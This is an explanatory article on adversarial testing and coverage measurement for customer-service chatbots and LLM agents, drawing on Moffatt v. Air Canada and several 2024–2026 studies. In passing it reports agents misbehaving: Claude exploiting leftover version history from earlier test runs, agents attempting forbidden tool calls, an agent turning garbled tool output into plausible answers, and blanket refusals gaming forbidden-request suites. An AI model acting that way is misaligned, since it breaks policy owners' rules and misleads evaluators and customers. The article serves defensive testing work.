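# Adversarial test generation and coverage for conversational AI agents

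## What conversational agents get wrong and what a test of one contains

A conversational agent is software that people operate by talking or typing to it. Airlines, banks and shops use them to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out requests such as booking a seat, freezing a card or issuing a refund. Testing an agent means holding conversations with it before customers do and checking both its replies and its actions. Adversarial test generation is the part of testing that produces conversations likely to go wrong. Coverage measures how much of the agent a set of tests has exercised.

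In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day his grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused because it did not accept claims after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

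The chatbot's reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which gave the opposite rule. Anyone who asked the same question and followed the link would have found the error. The airline made a note to update the chatbot only after a customer found it. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, still treats this ruling as the start of companies' legal exposure, and notes that an invented policy looks real when it comes through a company's own support channel.

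### Two kinds of agent

Some agents follow a design their developers drew up in advance. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) explains the parts of such an agent using one that makes appointments as an example. An intent is a goal the user may have, such as making an appointment, and the developers supply sample sentences for each one. A trained classifier tries to match each message to an intent. An entity is a type of value the agent can pick out of a sentence, such as a date or a service. If the user leaves out the date, the agent asks for it, which is called slot filling. Flows link the intents into the conversations the design allows. When no intent matches, the agent uses a fallback and asks the user to rephrase. Each intent can trigger an action, which is either a fixed text or a call to an outside service such as a calendar. Rasa, Dialogflow and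 Amazon Lex are common platforms for building these agents.

An agent built on a large language model usually has no such chart. Its developers write a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and connect the model to tools, which are functions it can call, for example to look up or cancel a booking. Many also add a knowledge base, which is a collection of documents the model can search. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term "harness" for the software around the model that passes messages in, runs the tool calls and returns the results.

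The rules for such an agent are mostly prose and can be very long. In the airline part of τ-bench, a family of public benchmarks for customer-service agents, the policy is a single text file, according to documentation from UK Government BEIS. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents and 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding them in those documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it. The best model tested in early 2026 completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Giving models the necessary documents raised the best figure only to 39.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules rather than finding them.

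Masserini (2026), in *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems*, describes both kinds of agent as a language component that interprets requests and produces replies, together with services that carry out the requests. A fault can occur in either part or in the hand-over between them, as when the agent understands "next Friday" correctly but passes the wrong date to the booking system.

### Wrong, beside the point, forbidden, refused

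The examples from here on concern an invented airline whose agent can look up, book, change and cancel flights. They rely on three of the airline's rules. A basic fare is fully refundable for 24 hours after purchase and not refundable afterwards. Nobody can change the date of a basic fare. The agent must not cancel anything until it has told the customer what the refund will be and the customer has explicitly agreed.

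A factual error is a reply that contradicts facts about the world, the agent's records or the documents it is supposed to use. For example, a customer who bought a $240 basic fare 30 hours ago asks, "What do I get back if I cancel?" The agent answers, "You will receive a full refund of $240." The booking record and the refund rule together show that this is false.

An irrelevant answer does not address what the user asked, even if everything in it is true. For example, the agent might answer the same question with "You can cancel any booking on our website or by phone," which does not tell the customer what the refund would be.

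An agent violates policy through what it does. If it responds to the question by cancelling the flight and reporting "I have cancelled your booking; no refund is due", its reply is accurate, but it has violated policy because the customer had only asked. In an unjustified refusal, the agent declines to do something the policy allows. For example, a customer who bought the ticket 20 hours ago is told the refund amount, agrees to cancel, and then gets the answer "I'm sorry, I can't cancel basic fares." That reply is also a factual error because it misstates the rule, and such overlaps are common. Moffatt's chatbot made a factual error but did not violate policy, because it promised a refund but never paid one.

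*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses slightly different categories, naming incorrect information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood intent as the natural failures of customer service. Separating the categories is useful because each requires different evidence. Testers can often recognize an irrelevant answer from the conversation alone, but they need the records or documents to identify a factual error, and the policy and a log of what the agent did to identify a violation.

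Violations also trade off against refusals. An agent that declines every request will never issue a forbidden refund, so it would get full marks on a suite made up only of forbidden requests. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, guards against this by including both tasks in which the agent must refuse and tasks in which it must act (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its Claude models and had to write tests for questions that should trigger a search and for questions that should not.

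### The parts of a test

The smallest dialogue test has two lines, a phrase a user might type and the reply the tester expects. Botium's *Testing Conversational AI*, the guide to a widely used testing tool, starts with a greeting and a greeting in return. It then replaces each line with a list, so that the tool sends six openings in turn, including "hello bot!" and "hey dude", and accepts any of several replies. For agents designed with a flow chart, the guide derives longer tests from the chart, one for each path from top to bottom.

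A test of an agent that acts on a database needs more parts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) defines a test as a description of the user's situation and request, the expected behaviour, and the initial state of the database. Practical tests also specify what must not happen, when to give up, and how to clean up before the next run. Here is a complete test for the invented airline.

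| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The customer wants to know what cancelling would bring, and ends up keeping the flight. |
| Starting state | Booking QX41, basic fare, $240, in the name of Ruiz, active. The test clock stands at 30 hours after purchase. |
| User messages | "I may have to drop my trip, booking QX41. What would I get back?" Then: "Can I move it to Friday instead?" Then: "Forget it, then." If the agent asks for a surname, the customer gives "Ruiz". |
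| Expected behaviour | The agent says that no refund is due and that the date cannot change. After the last message it leaves the booking alone or asks what the customer means. At the end QX41 is active, with its original date. |
| Forbidden behaviour | Any cancellation or change of QX41; any promise of a refund or a new date; general cancellation terms in place of an answer about this booking. |
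| Turn limit | Eight replies from the agent. If either question is still unanswered, the test fails. |
| Reset | A fresh session with no memory of earlier conversations; the database and clock return to the starting state. |

The "Forget it" in the last message is deliberately ambiguous. It could mean forgetting the idea of cancelling or forgetting the trip, and an agent that has been discussing cancellation for two turns may take it as consent. The test includes a standby surname because a fixed script breaks as soon as the agent asks something the author did not foresee. Moving the clock back to 20 hours after purchase reverses the correct answer about the refund, so the starting state has to include the time.

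Test results depend on resetting the test environment between runs. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. In the airline example, if one run wrongly cancels QX41, the next run would have no booking to discuss.

### Deciding what counts as correct

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is correct. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle is arithmetic. An oracle for a conversation is hard to build because a correct reply can take so many forms. If the list of accepted replies contains "No refund is due" and the agent writes "Sadly you wouldn't get anything back", a strict comparison wrongly reports a failure. A looser check can miss real failures. Clerissi and Micucci point out that a Botium test may specify neither a reply nor an intent, in which case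 it passes whatever the agent does.

A tester can check the database instead of relying on what the agent says. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the tester checks whether the reservation exists. This works for the end of the airline test, where QX41 is either active or not. It doesn't work for the refund question, because a false promise changes no record, and Moffatt's chatbot would have passed any check of that kind. A person or a program has to read the reply, and testers now often give that job to another language model.

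Even a sound comparison depends on the test author's idea of the right outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considered its solution better for the user than the expected one, though an airline might object. A test can mark such a solution as a failure, but only the policy's owner can decide whether it is acceptable.

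### Why a handful of tests is not enough

Users can phrase the same request in many ways. Botium's guide puts the test data for a medium-sized chatbot at more than 100,000 user phrases. Research on this problem predates the current language models. In *BoTest* (2018), Ruane, Faure and colleagues proposed altering sentences that an agent already understands, so that the tester knows the right interpretation in advance. Guichard, Ruane and colleagues tested a small airline agent with such "divergent" inputs in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases* (2019). The agent recognised 8 of 10 new cancellation requests written by people, but only 55% of those made by swapping synonyms into its own training sentences, and 26% when the synonyms were informal ones such as "nix" and "axe". Poor paraphrases may explain some of these failures, since in a separate check of 60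 machine-made paraphrases, 27 were not accepted by any of the four human judges.

Whether an agent understands a message can also depend on the turns before it. The airline agent might handle "Forget it, then" correctly as an opening message but misread it after two turns about cancelling. If a user can make any of ten kinds of request at each turn, five turns allow 100,000 different sequences, even with fixed wording. Yet the generation tools that Clerissi and Micucci reviewed for designed agents mostly cover only a single request and response.

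Agents also vary between runs. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, and a designed agent may pick at random among several prepared replies. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the best success rate fell from 25.5% on one attempt to 13.4% when the agent had to succeed on all four attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 25.5% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. So the agents did some tasks fairly dependably, could hardly do others at all, and succeeded only some of the time on a good many in between. A single passing run is least informative for these in-between tasks, which is why testers repeat tests.

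### Adversarial tests and benchmark scores

A test is "adversarial" here if the tester chose it for its chance of exposing a failure. The user in the test need not be malicious. Some adversarial tests imitate a customer who lies about a purchase date to get a refund, but others imitate a customer who types "Forget it, then" and is only being brief. Guichard and colleagues wrote that they wanted to reproduce the slang and mistakes of ordinary users, not to trick the agent as such. Nonsense that no customer would send may also produce a failure, but the agent's owner has less reason to care about it.

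Testing a deployed agent also differs from scoring a model on a benchmark, even when the tests look alike. A benchmark such as τ-bench compares models by giving them the same tasks in an imaginary company and reporting how many each one completes. An airline wants to know which of its rules its agent breaks, so a score of 95% is of little use until somebody looks at the 5% of tests the agent failed.

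Faulty tests cause different problems when ranking models than when a company tests its own agent. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set reports known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 tasks. A ranking of models might still be correct if the bad tasks lower every model's score about equally. In an airline's own test suite, each wrong answer key either leads a developer to look for a fault that does not exist or lets a real one go undetected.

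A good score for the underlying model also doesn't guarantee a good score for the product. Anthropic stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A high-scoring model can repeat Air Canada's mistake if it is given an out-of-date refund page, even when it reads the page correctly.

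## Choosing what to count as covered

Coverage is a fraction. The tester lists the things the tests ought to exercise, called coverage items, runs the tests, and counts the items that came up at least once:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed items that at least one test exercised}}{\text{all listed items}}$$

A coverage percentage is easy to calculate, but readers can't interpret it unless they know which items were counted. In the complete test for the invented airline, a customer asks what refund they would get for cancelling a 30-hour-old basic fare, asks to move it to Friday, and then types "Forget it, then." This conversation involves all three of the airline's rules, which cover refunds, date changes and consent before a cancellation, so coverage is 100% if the tester counts rules. The agent has four tools, for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling flights. If it behaves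 correctly here, it uses only the lookup tool, so coverage is 25% if the tester counts tools. A stricter tester might split each rule into the case where it permits something and the case where it forbids it. The conversation reaches only the forbidding case of each rule, which makes coverage three items out of six, or 50%.

Each item counts once toward coverage, no matter how many tests exercise it, so adding a thousand paraphrases of a question already tested does not increase coverage. An item counts as covered even if the test fails.

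Testers also have to decide what counts as "exercised". *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), which scores single conversations rather than test suites, applies three increasingly strict standards to each thing the user has asked for. The loosest requires only that a suitable tool call returned a usable response. The next also requires valid arguments, and the strictest requires the call's references to point to the right people or items. An agent that looked up the wrong Mr Ruiz's booking could meet the loosest standard. The coverage criteria generally used for agents are about as loose, because they record that something happened without checking whether it happened correctly.

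### Lists that come with the design

A designed agent already has a list of things to cover, because its developers had to enter every intent, entity and flow into the platform. In *Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents*, Cañizares, Ávila and colleagues (2024) observed that testers had no established way to measure how much of such a design their tests covered. They proposed coverage criteria that work across platforms and a generator that writes tests to meet them. On open-source Dialogflow and Rasa agents, their approach increased coverage and cut testing time compared with an existing tool.

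*Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025) adapts the same group's model, which describes a designed agent by its intents, entities, parameters, actions and flows. Testers can measure coverage of any of these, and some are much easier to cover fully than others. Pérez-Soler, Guerra and de Lara (2026), in *A model-based solution for automated (Re-)engineering of task-oriented chatbots*, use a pizzeria as an example. The message "I'd like a big Hawaiian pizza" triggers the intent of ordering a pizza and fills two parameters, size and type. A parameter is a variable that holds a value from the conversation, and its entity determines which values it can take. That one message covers the ordering intent, both parameters and both entities, but it doesn't test whether the agent can handle a small pizza or ask for a missing size.

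A test can also cover an entity without covering every parameter that uses it. For example, the airline's booking intent might have two parameters, an outbound date and a return date, that both use the same date entity. A test that books a one-way flight covers the entity completely but does not cover the return date.

Tests can also cover an entity and miss most of its values. If the pizzeria sells 20 kinds of pizza and the tests order only the Hawaiian, they cover the entity for pizza types but only 5% of its values. To reach such missed inputs, Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, built CTG, a generator that reads alternative phrases and values from the agent's own files and writes further tests with them. A new value may also change the path of the conversation, as when a customer orders a pizza instead of a hamburger.

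Google's Dialogflow CX platform has had a built-in coverage report since at least January 2022, when Irani (2022), in *Test Cases in Dialogflow CX*, demonstrated it on a small agent for a chain of holiday resorts. An agent on this platform moves between "pages", each of which is a state of the conversation, such as waiting for a travel date. The current documentation, Google Cloud's *Test cases*, describes three tabs in the report, and the technical reference, Google Cloud's *Method*, defines a separate percentage for each:

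- Intent coverage is the share of the agent's intents that at least one test triggers.
- Transition coverage is the share of possible moves between pages that at least one test makes. It includes moves that follow an event as well as those that follow a user's message or a condition.
- Route-group coverage is the share of moves used within route groups, which are sets of transitions that developers can reuse on several pages. The transition figure leaves these out.

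None of these percentages depends on what the agent tells the customer. Dialogflow's older tests, now called "legacy", compare each turn with a saved conversation. The intent and the page have to match, but a changed reply produces only a warning. This is sensible because, as Google says, an agent's wording often varies while its state stays the same. But somebody could change "no refund is due" to "a full refund is due" on the right page, and every legacy test would still pass with full coverage. In the newer type of test, a tester can add an expected reply for any turn.

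Testers have to count coverage from what the agent did, not from what the test's author intended. Clerissi and colleagues point out that a generated test may skip a greeting the agent requires, in which case the agent only asks the user to rephrase. A tester who counted intents from the script would credit that test with intents it never reached. Clerissi and colleagues plan to compare five generators on 45 designed agents, and will configure the platforms to log which intents each test exercised.

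### Every transition or every path

Covering all the transitions in a flow takes much less than covering all the ways through it. Suppose the invented airline has a designed flow for cancellations with three steps:

1. The agent finds the booking, either by its reference number or by the customer's surname.
2. It states the refund, which is either the full fare or nothing.
3. The customer either agrees, and the agent cancels the flight, or declines, and the agent leaves it alone.

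Two conversations are enough to cover every transition. In one, the customer gives a reference number, hears that the full fare will be refunded, and agrees. In the other, the customer gives a surname, hears that no refund is due, and declines. These tests reach 100% transition coverage but only 25% path coverage, because three two-way choices make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete paths and the tests follow two of them.

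Now suppose the developers forgot to make the agent save the reference number when it finds a booking by surname. The agent can state the refund without the number, but needs it to cancel. It sends the booking system an empty reference, and the customer reads "Your flight is cancelled" although the booking is unchanged. This fault appears only when a customer gives a surname and then agrees to cancel. The suite tests both transitions, but in separate conversations, so both pass.

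A test suite that follows every path also covers every transition, but a suite that covers every transition can miss some paths when one choice follows another. With ten two-way choices in a row, two tests can cover every transition, but covering every path takes 1,024. If the customer can also go back and ask about another booking, the flow contains a loop, and the number of paths is unlimited unless the tester sets a limit. Botium's advice to write one test for each path through the chart therefore works for small charts without loops.

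A compromise is to count short sequences. Clerissi and colleagues plan to measure how well tests use the services behind an agent by counting distinct sequences of a fixed number of operations. They sort the values in each call into a few classes to keep the list finite. Whole numbers, for instance, become "0", "1" and "more than 1", so booking one double room and booking five are different items. For the airline's flow, a list of two-step sequences would include "find by surname, then cancel". The two tests above don't cover that sequence, so the tester would know to try it next.

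### Counting the declared parts of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model has no flow chart whose parts can be counted, but its developers still declare some things in code. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) counts those. It deals with products that divide the work among several agents, which each have their own instructions and tools and hand the conversation to one another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software reads the program and lists the agents, the tools, which tools each agent may use, and which other agents it may hand over to.

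Kahani and Bagherzadeh apply four criteria to the structure of their main example, an airline customer service system from OpenAI's published sample code. A triage agent receives the customer's first message and has no tools of its own. A questions agent can look up answers to common questions, and a seat agent can change a passenger's seat. The triage agent can hand the conversation to either of them, and each can hand it back.

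Agent coverage measures whether the tests reached each of the 3 agents. Allowed-tool coverage measures whether each agent called each tool it may use, which gives 2 items here. Restricted-tool coverage concerns the tools an agent must not use, and has 4 items because each of the two tools is restricted for two agents. Handover coverage counts each direction of each permitted handover separately, which gives another 4. The list therefore has 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 items. If a criterion has no items, as when an agent has no restricted tools, its coverage counts as 100% by convention.

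A customer cannot observe most of this, so black-box testing cannot measure it, and the tester needs a record of what happened inside the agent. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable record, based on work at BMW and Amazon Web Services. Each turn of the conversation produces a trace with a separate entry for every model call, tool use and memory access. A shared identifier links the traces of one conversation.

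An allowed tool is covered when the agent calls it. For a restricted tool, Kahani and Bagherzadeh require a record that the restriction came into play. This can be a call that the surrounding software rejected, or a refusal or attempted use in the trace. If the absence of a call were enough, a test consisting only of the word "hello" would cover every restriction in the product, because a greeting gives the agent no reason to call a restricted tool. An attempted violation counts as coverage just as a refusal does, because coverage records only that the restriction was tested, while the test's verdict records whether it held.

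The 13 items also show what can go wrong when a tester reports one total. Consider two invented suites for the same product.

Suite A is one long, friendly conversation. The customer asks about baggage, then asks for seat 14C, then asks whether a cat can travel on the plane. The conversation goes from triage to the questions agent, back to triage, to the seat agent, back to triage, and finally to the questions agent. The customer never asks an agent to do something it shouldn't.

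Suite B has four short conversations. In one, the customer asks about baggage, and in another, the customer asks for a new seat. Neither conversation returns to triage. In the other two, the customer insists that the triage agent change the seat or look up the baggage rule itself. The agent refuses both times without handing over the conversation, and the trace records the refusals.

| Criterion | Suite A | Suite B |
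|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Allowed tools called | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Restricted tools probed | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Handovers observed | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Total | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |

The four percentages have to be reported separately, because the total can hide a category that was never tested. Suite A has never tested a restriction, yet its total is the same as Suite B's. The total is even less informative for bigger products, because the number of restrictions grows faster than the number of other items. The largest workflow that Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied has 12 agents and 12 tools, with each tool allowed to only one agent, so 12 × 11 = 132 of the 167 items to cover are restrictions. A suite that tested all 132 but never observed a permitted handover or tool call would still score at least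 79%.

### Results on ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted 403 items from ten workflows, most of them demonstrations or research projects. For each item, they had a language model write a customer message that might exercise it, without naming the tool or agent. They then ran the message and checked the trace for evidence that it had exercised the item. If the evidence was missing, they showed the model what had happened and had it try again, up to five times. The same small model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote the messages and ran the agents under test, and they used stand-ins for the real tools.

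The generated messages exercised 45 of 65 allowed-tool items (69%) and 31 of 41 handovers (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 (72%) and 36 of 48 (75%), but the figures for the individual workflows add up to the smaller numbers, and only those fit the total of 403. In four small workflows where every tool was at most one handover from the start, the messages exercised all seven allowed-tool items. Tools two handovers away were harder to reach, as were agents whose jobs overlapped with another agent's.

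Some of the misses reflect errors in the list more than gaps in the tests. Eleven of the 20 uncovered tool items came from one investment workflow, where the extraction had listed many handovers as tools. The test software could not call them as tools, so no customer's message would have covered them. Any automatically extracted list may contain items that are impossible to cover. Until someone removes them, coverage cannot reach 100%, and a low figure may lead testers to spend time on conversations that cannot happen.

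An item can also be uncovered because the agent is at fault. In one workflow, an assistant was supposed to hand over to a Spanish-speaking colleague if the user preferred Spanish. The generator's third message said that the user was more comfortable in Spanish, but the assistant answered in Spanish instead of handing over. The fourth message asked it to reply in Spanish or connect the user with somebody who could, and the assistant handed over. The procedure discarded the third message as a failed attempt and kept the fourth, although under the workflow's rule the third should have been enough. Rewriting tests until the agent does what the list requires raises coverage, but it can discard conversations that a developer ought to see.

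The restricted-tool result, 23 of 248, counts the restrictions for which the generated message got an agent to attempt the forbidden call, so a lower number is better, unlike in the other two results. The violations came from six of the ten workflows. In one, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to try a web search it was not supposed to make. In the other 225 cases, up to five attempts by one small model did not break the restriction, but this doesn't establish that those restrictions hold.

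The count may also be too low. In the customer-service example, a message meant to provoke a violation by the seat agent led the triage agent to try the question lookup, which it was forbidden to use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored each restriction only by the test written for it, so this workflow scored 0 of 4. Their own coverage formula lets any test cover any item, so under it this attempt would have covered one of the four. But the violations are partly a product of the test set-up. The published triage agent has no tools, so a real customer could not get it to look anything up. The experiment replaced the forbidden tools with stand-ins that recorded attempts to use them. The 23 attempts therefore show what these agents would do if they had such a tool, which is useful to a developer who is about to add one.

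All of these results come from a single run of each workflow, so a second run could produce different conversations and counts. The runs took about 11 hours in total, almost half of it on the workflow with 132 restrictions.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that covering every item "does not, by itself, guarantee semantic correctness, safety, or output quality". In one experiment, they made a tool return garbled data, and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The test passed because the agent had called the right tool, had not crashed, and had not shown the customer an internal error message. An airline agent could likewise reach the right colleague and call the right tool but still promise the $240 refund.

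### Other things a tester can list

A tester who wants to cover rules such as "A basic fare is not refundable after 24 hours" needs a separate list of them, because they don't appear in a flow chart or a diagram of agents and tools.

The most direct choice is a list of the behaviours the agent's owner has promised. Vapi's *Plan test coverage*, a guide from a company whose customers build voice agents, recommends mapping behaviour rather than exact wording. It recommends that, before launch, every main customer goal have an end-to-end test and a test of at least one likely failure. Every high-risk decision should be tested with cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. For the airline, that would mean testing a cancellation with consent and one without.

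Testers can count more finely by looking at the conditions within a policy rule, but they have to decide how finely. *AdaT²* (2026) cites a rule from the simulated bank in τ³-bench, a successor to the τ-bench airline tests: the agent may change an account only after the user has correctly given at least two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number and address). Suppose a single test has the customer correctly give only a birth date and email. Coverage is 100% if the tester counts rules, and 50% if the tester counts the two sides of the condition, enough details and too few. It is about 6% if the tester counts all 16 combinations of details given correctly or not, of which 11 should allow changes and five should not. Most testers would choose something in between, such as testing one and two correct details, where an agent that miscounts would make a mistake. Testers who cannot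 read the policy can recover some of its conditions by talking to the agent, as both *AdaT²* and *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) do.

Coverage can also be defined by a list of questions that customers ask. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* measures generated tests against 127 reference queries for a general support agent. A generator that tracked coverage gaps and targeted them in each new round matched 86.6% of the queries. DeepEval's generator, which works through the agent's documents in one pass, matched 15.7%, because its tests concentrated on the most prominent topic. Merging similar tests then removed about a third of them while coverage rose slightly, so a larger suite does not necessarily cover more. Deciding whether a test matches a query requires judgement. Two judges agreed on 89% to 95% of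 the individual matches and ranked the generators in the same order.

Lists of facts and wordings take a lot of work to complete. A knowledge base may hold hundreds of documents, each with dozens of statements, though a single item on bereavement fares would have been enough to expose the error in Air Canada's chatbot. Wordings need a separate list because testing an intent with one polite phrase shows little about how an agent handles slang, which caused failures in the agent Guichard and colleagues tested. Testers can list features of wording, such as politeness and slang, individually or in combination.

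Developers can also count which lines of the agent's own code the tests run, as they would for any software. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten popular open-source agent systems, mostly for programming and research. They singled out the code that depends on the model's output, such as the part that identifies which tool to call. The developers' tests ran on average 44% of those lines and 41% of the branches, which are the alternative paths the code can take at each decision. Line coverage ranged from 5% in one system to 93% in another. In customer service, this method misses rules that exist only in the prompt, such as a refund rule. Some researchers also count the neurons inside the model that tests activate.

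| List | An item for the airline | What the tester needs | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented behaviours | The agent states the refund before it cancels | A current description of what the agent should do | Behaviour that nobody thought to write down |
| Policy conditions | Basic fare, more than 24 hours after purchase: no refund | The policy, divided into conditions, or limits inferred from conversations | Requests that no rule addresses; true answers to the wrong question |
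| Real user queries | "Can my sister use my ticket?" | Conversation logs, and a way to decide whether a test matches a query | Requests that customers have not made yet, including those about new products |
| Knowledge-base facts | Nobody can change the date of a basic fare | Documents divided into single statements, with a question for each | Statements that are out of date; forbidden actions |
| Features of the wording | Slang, a typing error, two requests in one message | A set of features, and a way to produce or recognise each one | Rules and requests that the tests never raise in any wording |
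| Program code | The branch that runs when the model asks for a tool that does not exist | The source code, and software that records which lines run | Mistakes in the prompt, the documents or the model's reasoning |

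## Writing test dialogues from the agent's design and procedures

Testers who have a list of coverage items still need conversations that reach those items. If they can read the agent's design files, code or written procedures, they can use software to generate most of the conversations from that material. Testers who can only exchange messages with the agent have to work out its rules first, which requires other methods.

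### Tests from training phrases

Developers have already written much of the test data when they design an agent, including the sample sentences for each intent and the agent's replies. Botium can import both from a Dialogflow agent, copying the sample sentences into phrase lists and reconstructing longer conversations from the design. According to Clerissi and colleagues, it sends every combination of the listed phrases when it runs a test, so a conversation of three messages with ten phrasings each becomes 1,000 tests.

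Tests of this kind mostly check whether the agent recognises sentences from its own training data, which is the easiest case. Charm, an open-source tool, takes Botium's tests and rewrites the customer's lines, for instance by swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back. It keeps the expected reply, since the new sentence should mean the same as the old one. Sometimes the rewrite changes the meaning or produces a sentence that no customer would type, as happened with many of the paraphrases that Guichard and colleagues checked.

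Botium and Charm are static generators. They read the agent's files without running the agent, so they have to predict its replies. CTG, the generator that Rapisarda and colleagues built, writes its tests while it talks to the agent:

1. It takes one Botium test per intent as a seed and looks up every other phrase that could open that conversation. Each phrase starts a new test.
2. It sends the opening message and records the agent's actual reply as the expected one.
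3. If the reply asks for a value, such as the type of appointment, CTG looks up all the values the agent accepts. It continues the current test with the first value and sets up a new test for each of the others, with the same conversation up to that point. If the reply doesn't ask for a value, CTG takes the next message from the seed test, along with its alternative phrasings.
4. It carries on until it has no more messages to send, and then completes the tests it had set aside.
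5. After each conversation it runs a clean-up routine, which the tester has to supply, to remove whatever the test left behind, such as events in a calendar.

Rapisarda and colleagues compared the three tools on seven small Dialogflow agents with 3 to 11 intents each. They ran every generated test 15 times on the unaltered agent and inspected the failures by hand to identify those caused by faulty tests. They judged 95% of CTG's 546 tests correct, compared with 82% of Charm's 106 and 61% of Botium's 525. Charm generated fewer tests because it often failed to produce any for intents that become available only after others.

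CTG's advantage depends heavily on the agent being tested, and a hotel-booking agent accounts for most of the gap between CTG and Botium. Each tool wrote 233 tests for that agent, and 80% of Botium's were wrong, compared with 4% of CTG's. Without that agent, Botium's share of correct tests rises to about 93%, while CTG's stays at about 95%. CTG still leads when all seven agents are given equal weight, with 88% of tests correct, compared with 83% for Charm and 74% for Botium. However, it did worse than both other tools on two agents, one for weather forecasts and one for appointments.

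### Why predicted replies go wrong

A static generator can use a training phrase out of context, as happened with the study's currency-converting agent. One of the agent's training phrases is "now into Euros", which makes sense only after the user has already asked for a conversion. Botium's test used it as an opening message and expected a converted amount, but the agent replied that the conversion parameters were invalid. CTG first asked to convert 30 dollars, so the agent answered "now into Euros" with an amount.

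Some replies also depend on things outside the design files. An appointment agent confirms a booking only if the slot is free, and a static generator can't determine whether it will be. An earlier test may have taken the slot, since the tests from Botium and Charm don't undo their changes. CTG avoids these problems, but tests from all three tools can fail when an agent chooses among several wordings. The hotel agent sometimes opens with "Good day" instead of "Hi", and a test that expects one greeting fails when the agent uses the other.

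Recording real replies introduces a different risk, because the agent's current behaviour becomes the standard for correctness. In the study, a test counts as "correct" if it passes reliably on the current agent. If CTG had recorded Air Canada's chatbot, the false rule about bereavement refunds would have become the expected reply, and the test would have failed once somebody corrected it. Such tests are regression tests, which detect changes in behaviour. Before relying on them, a person should read the recorded replies once and remove any wrong ones.

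Recordings can also go out of date. The expected reply in the currency test gives 30 dollars as 27.642 euros, so an exact comparison will fail when the exchange rate changes unless the tester holds the rate constant. Because all three tools start from sentences the agent should understand, they rarely test how it handles a badly formed request.

### From a written procedure to a test

Many agents built on language models follow procedures written in prose and have no training phrases to import. In *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents*, Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida (2024) present a method they developed at Zendesk, a customer-service software company, for turning such procedures into tests. They used it to create ALMITA, a set of 1,420 customer-support tests. Their running example is a shop's rule that customers whose order has not arrived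 may cancel it or get a refund if they give a correct order number.

1. The process starts from an intent, here "order not received". A language model can invent a list of intents, or a company can supply its own.
2. The model writes a procedure for that intent. The prompt forbids vague steps such as "explain the company's policy" and conditions that the procedure doesn't resolve. A company that has real procedures can use those instead.
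3. The model lists the tools an agent would need to follow the procedure, with their inputs and outputs. For this procedure, they look up, cancel and refund an order.
4. The model converts the procedure into a flow graph. Each node is something the agent does, and each link is a customer's reply or a tool's result. From the lookup, one link leads to the question whether the customer wants to cancel or get a refund, and another leads to a message that the order was not found.
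5. The model converts the flow graph into a conversation graph, where the customer's messages are nodes too. A path through this graph already has the order of a dialogue.
6. A program adds noise. After some of the agent's messages (20% is the suggested rate), it inserts a customer message that strays from the procedure or tries to manipulate the agent. The expected response is always that the agent is only there to help with the original issue.
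7. The program samples paths through the graph, from the first message to an ending.
8. The model writes a full dialogue for each path.
9. The program cuts each dialogue into tests. A test contains the conversation up to a customer's message or a tool's result, and the expected behaviour is whatever the agent does next in the dialogue.

The path sampling in step 7 is designed to reach neglected branches. The program gives every node a weight $w$, which is one plus the number of times earlier paths visited it. When several nodes can come next, it chooses node $n$ with probability

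$$P(n) = \frac{1/w_n}{\sum_m 1/w_m}$$

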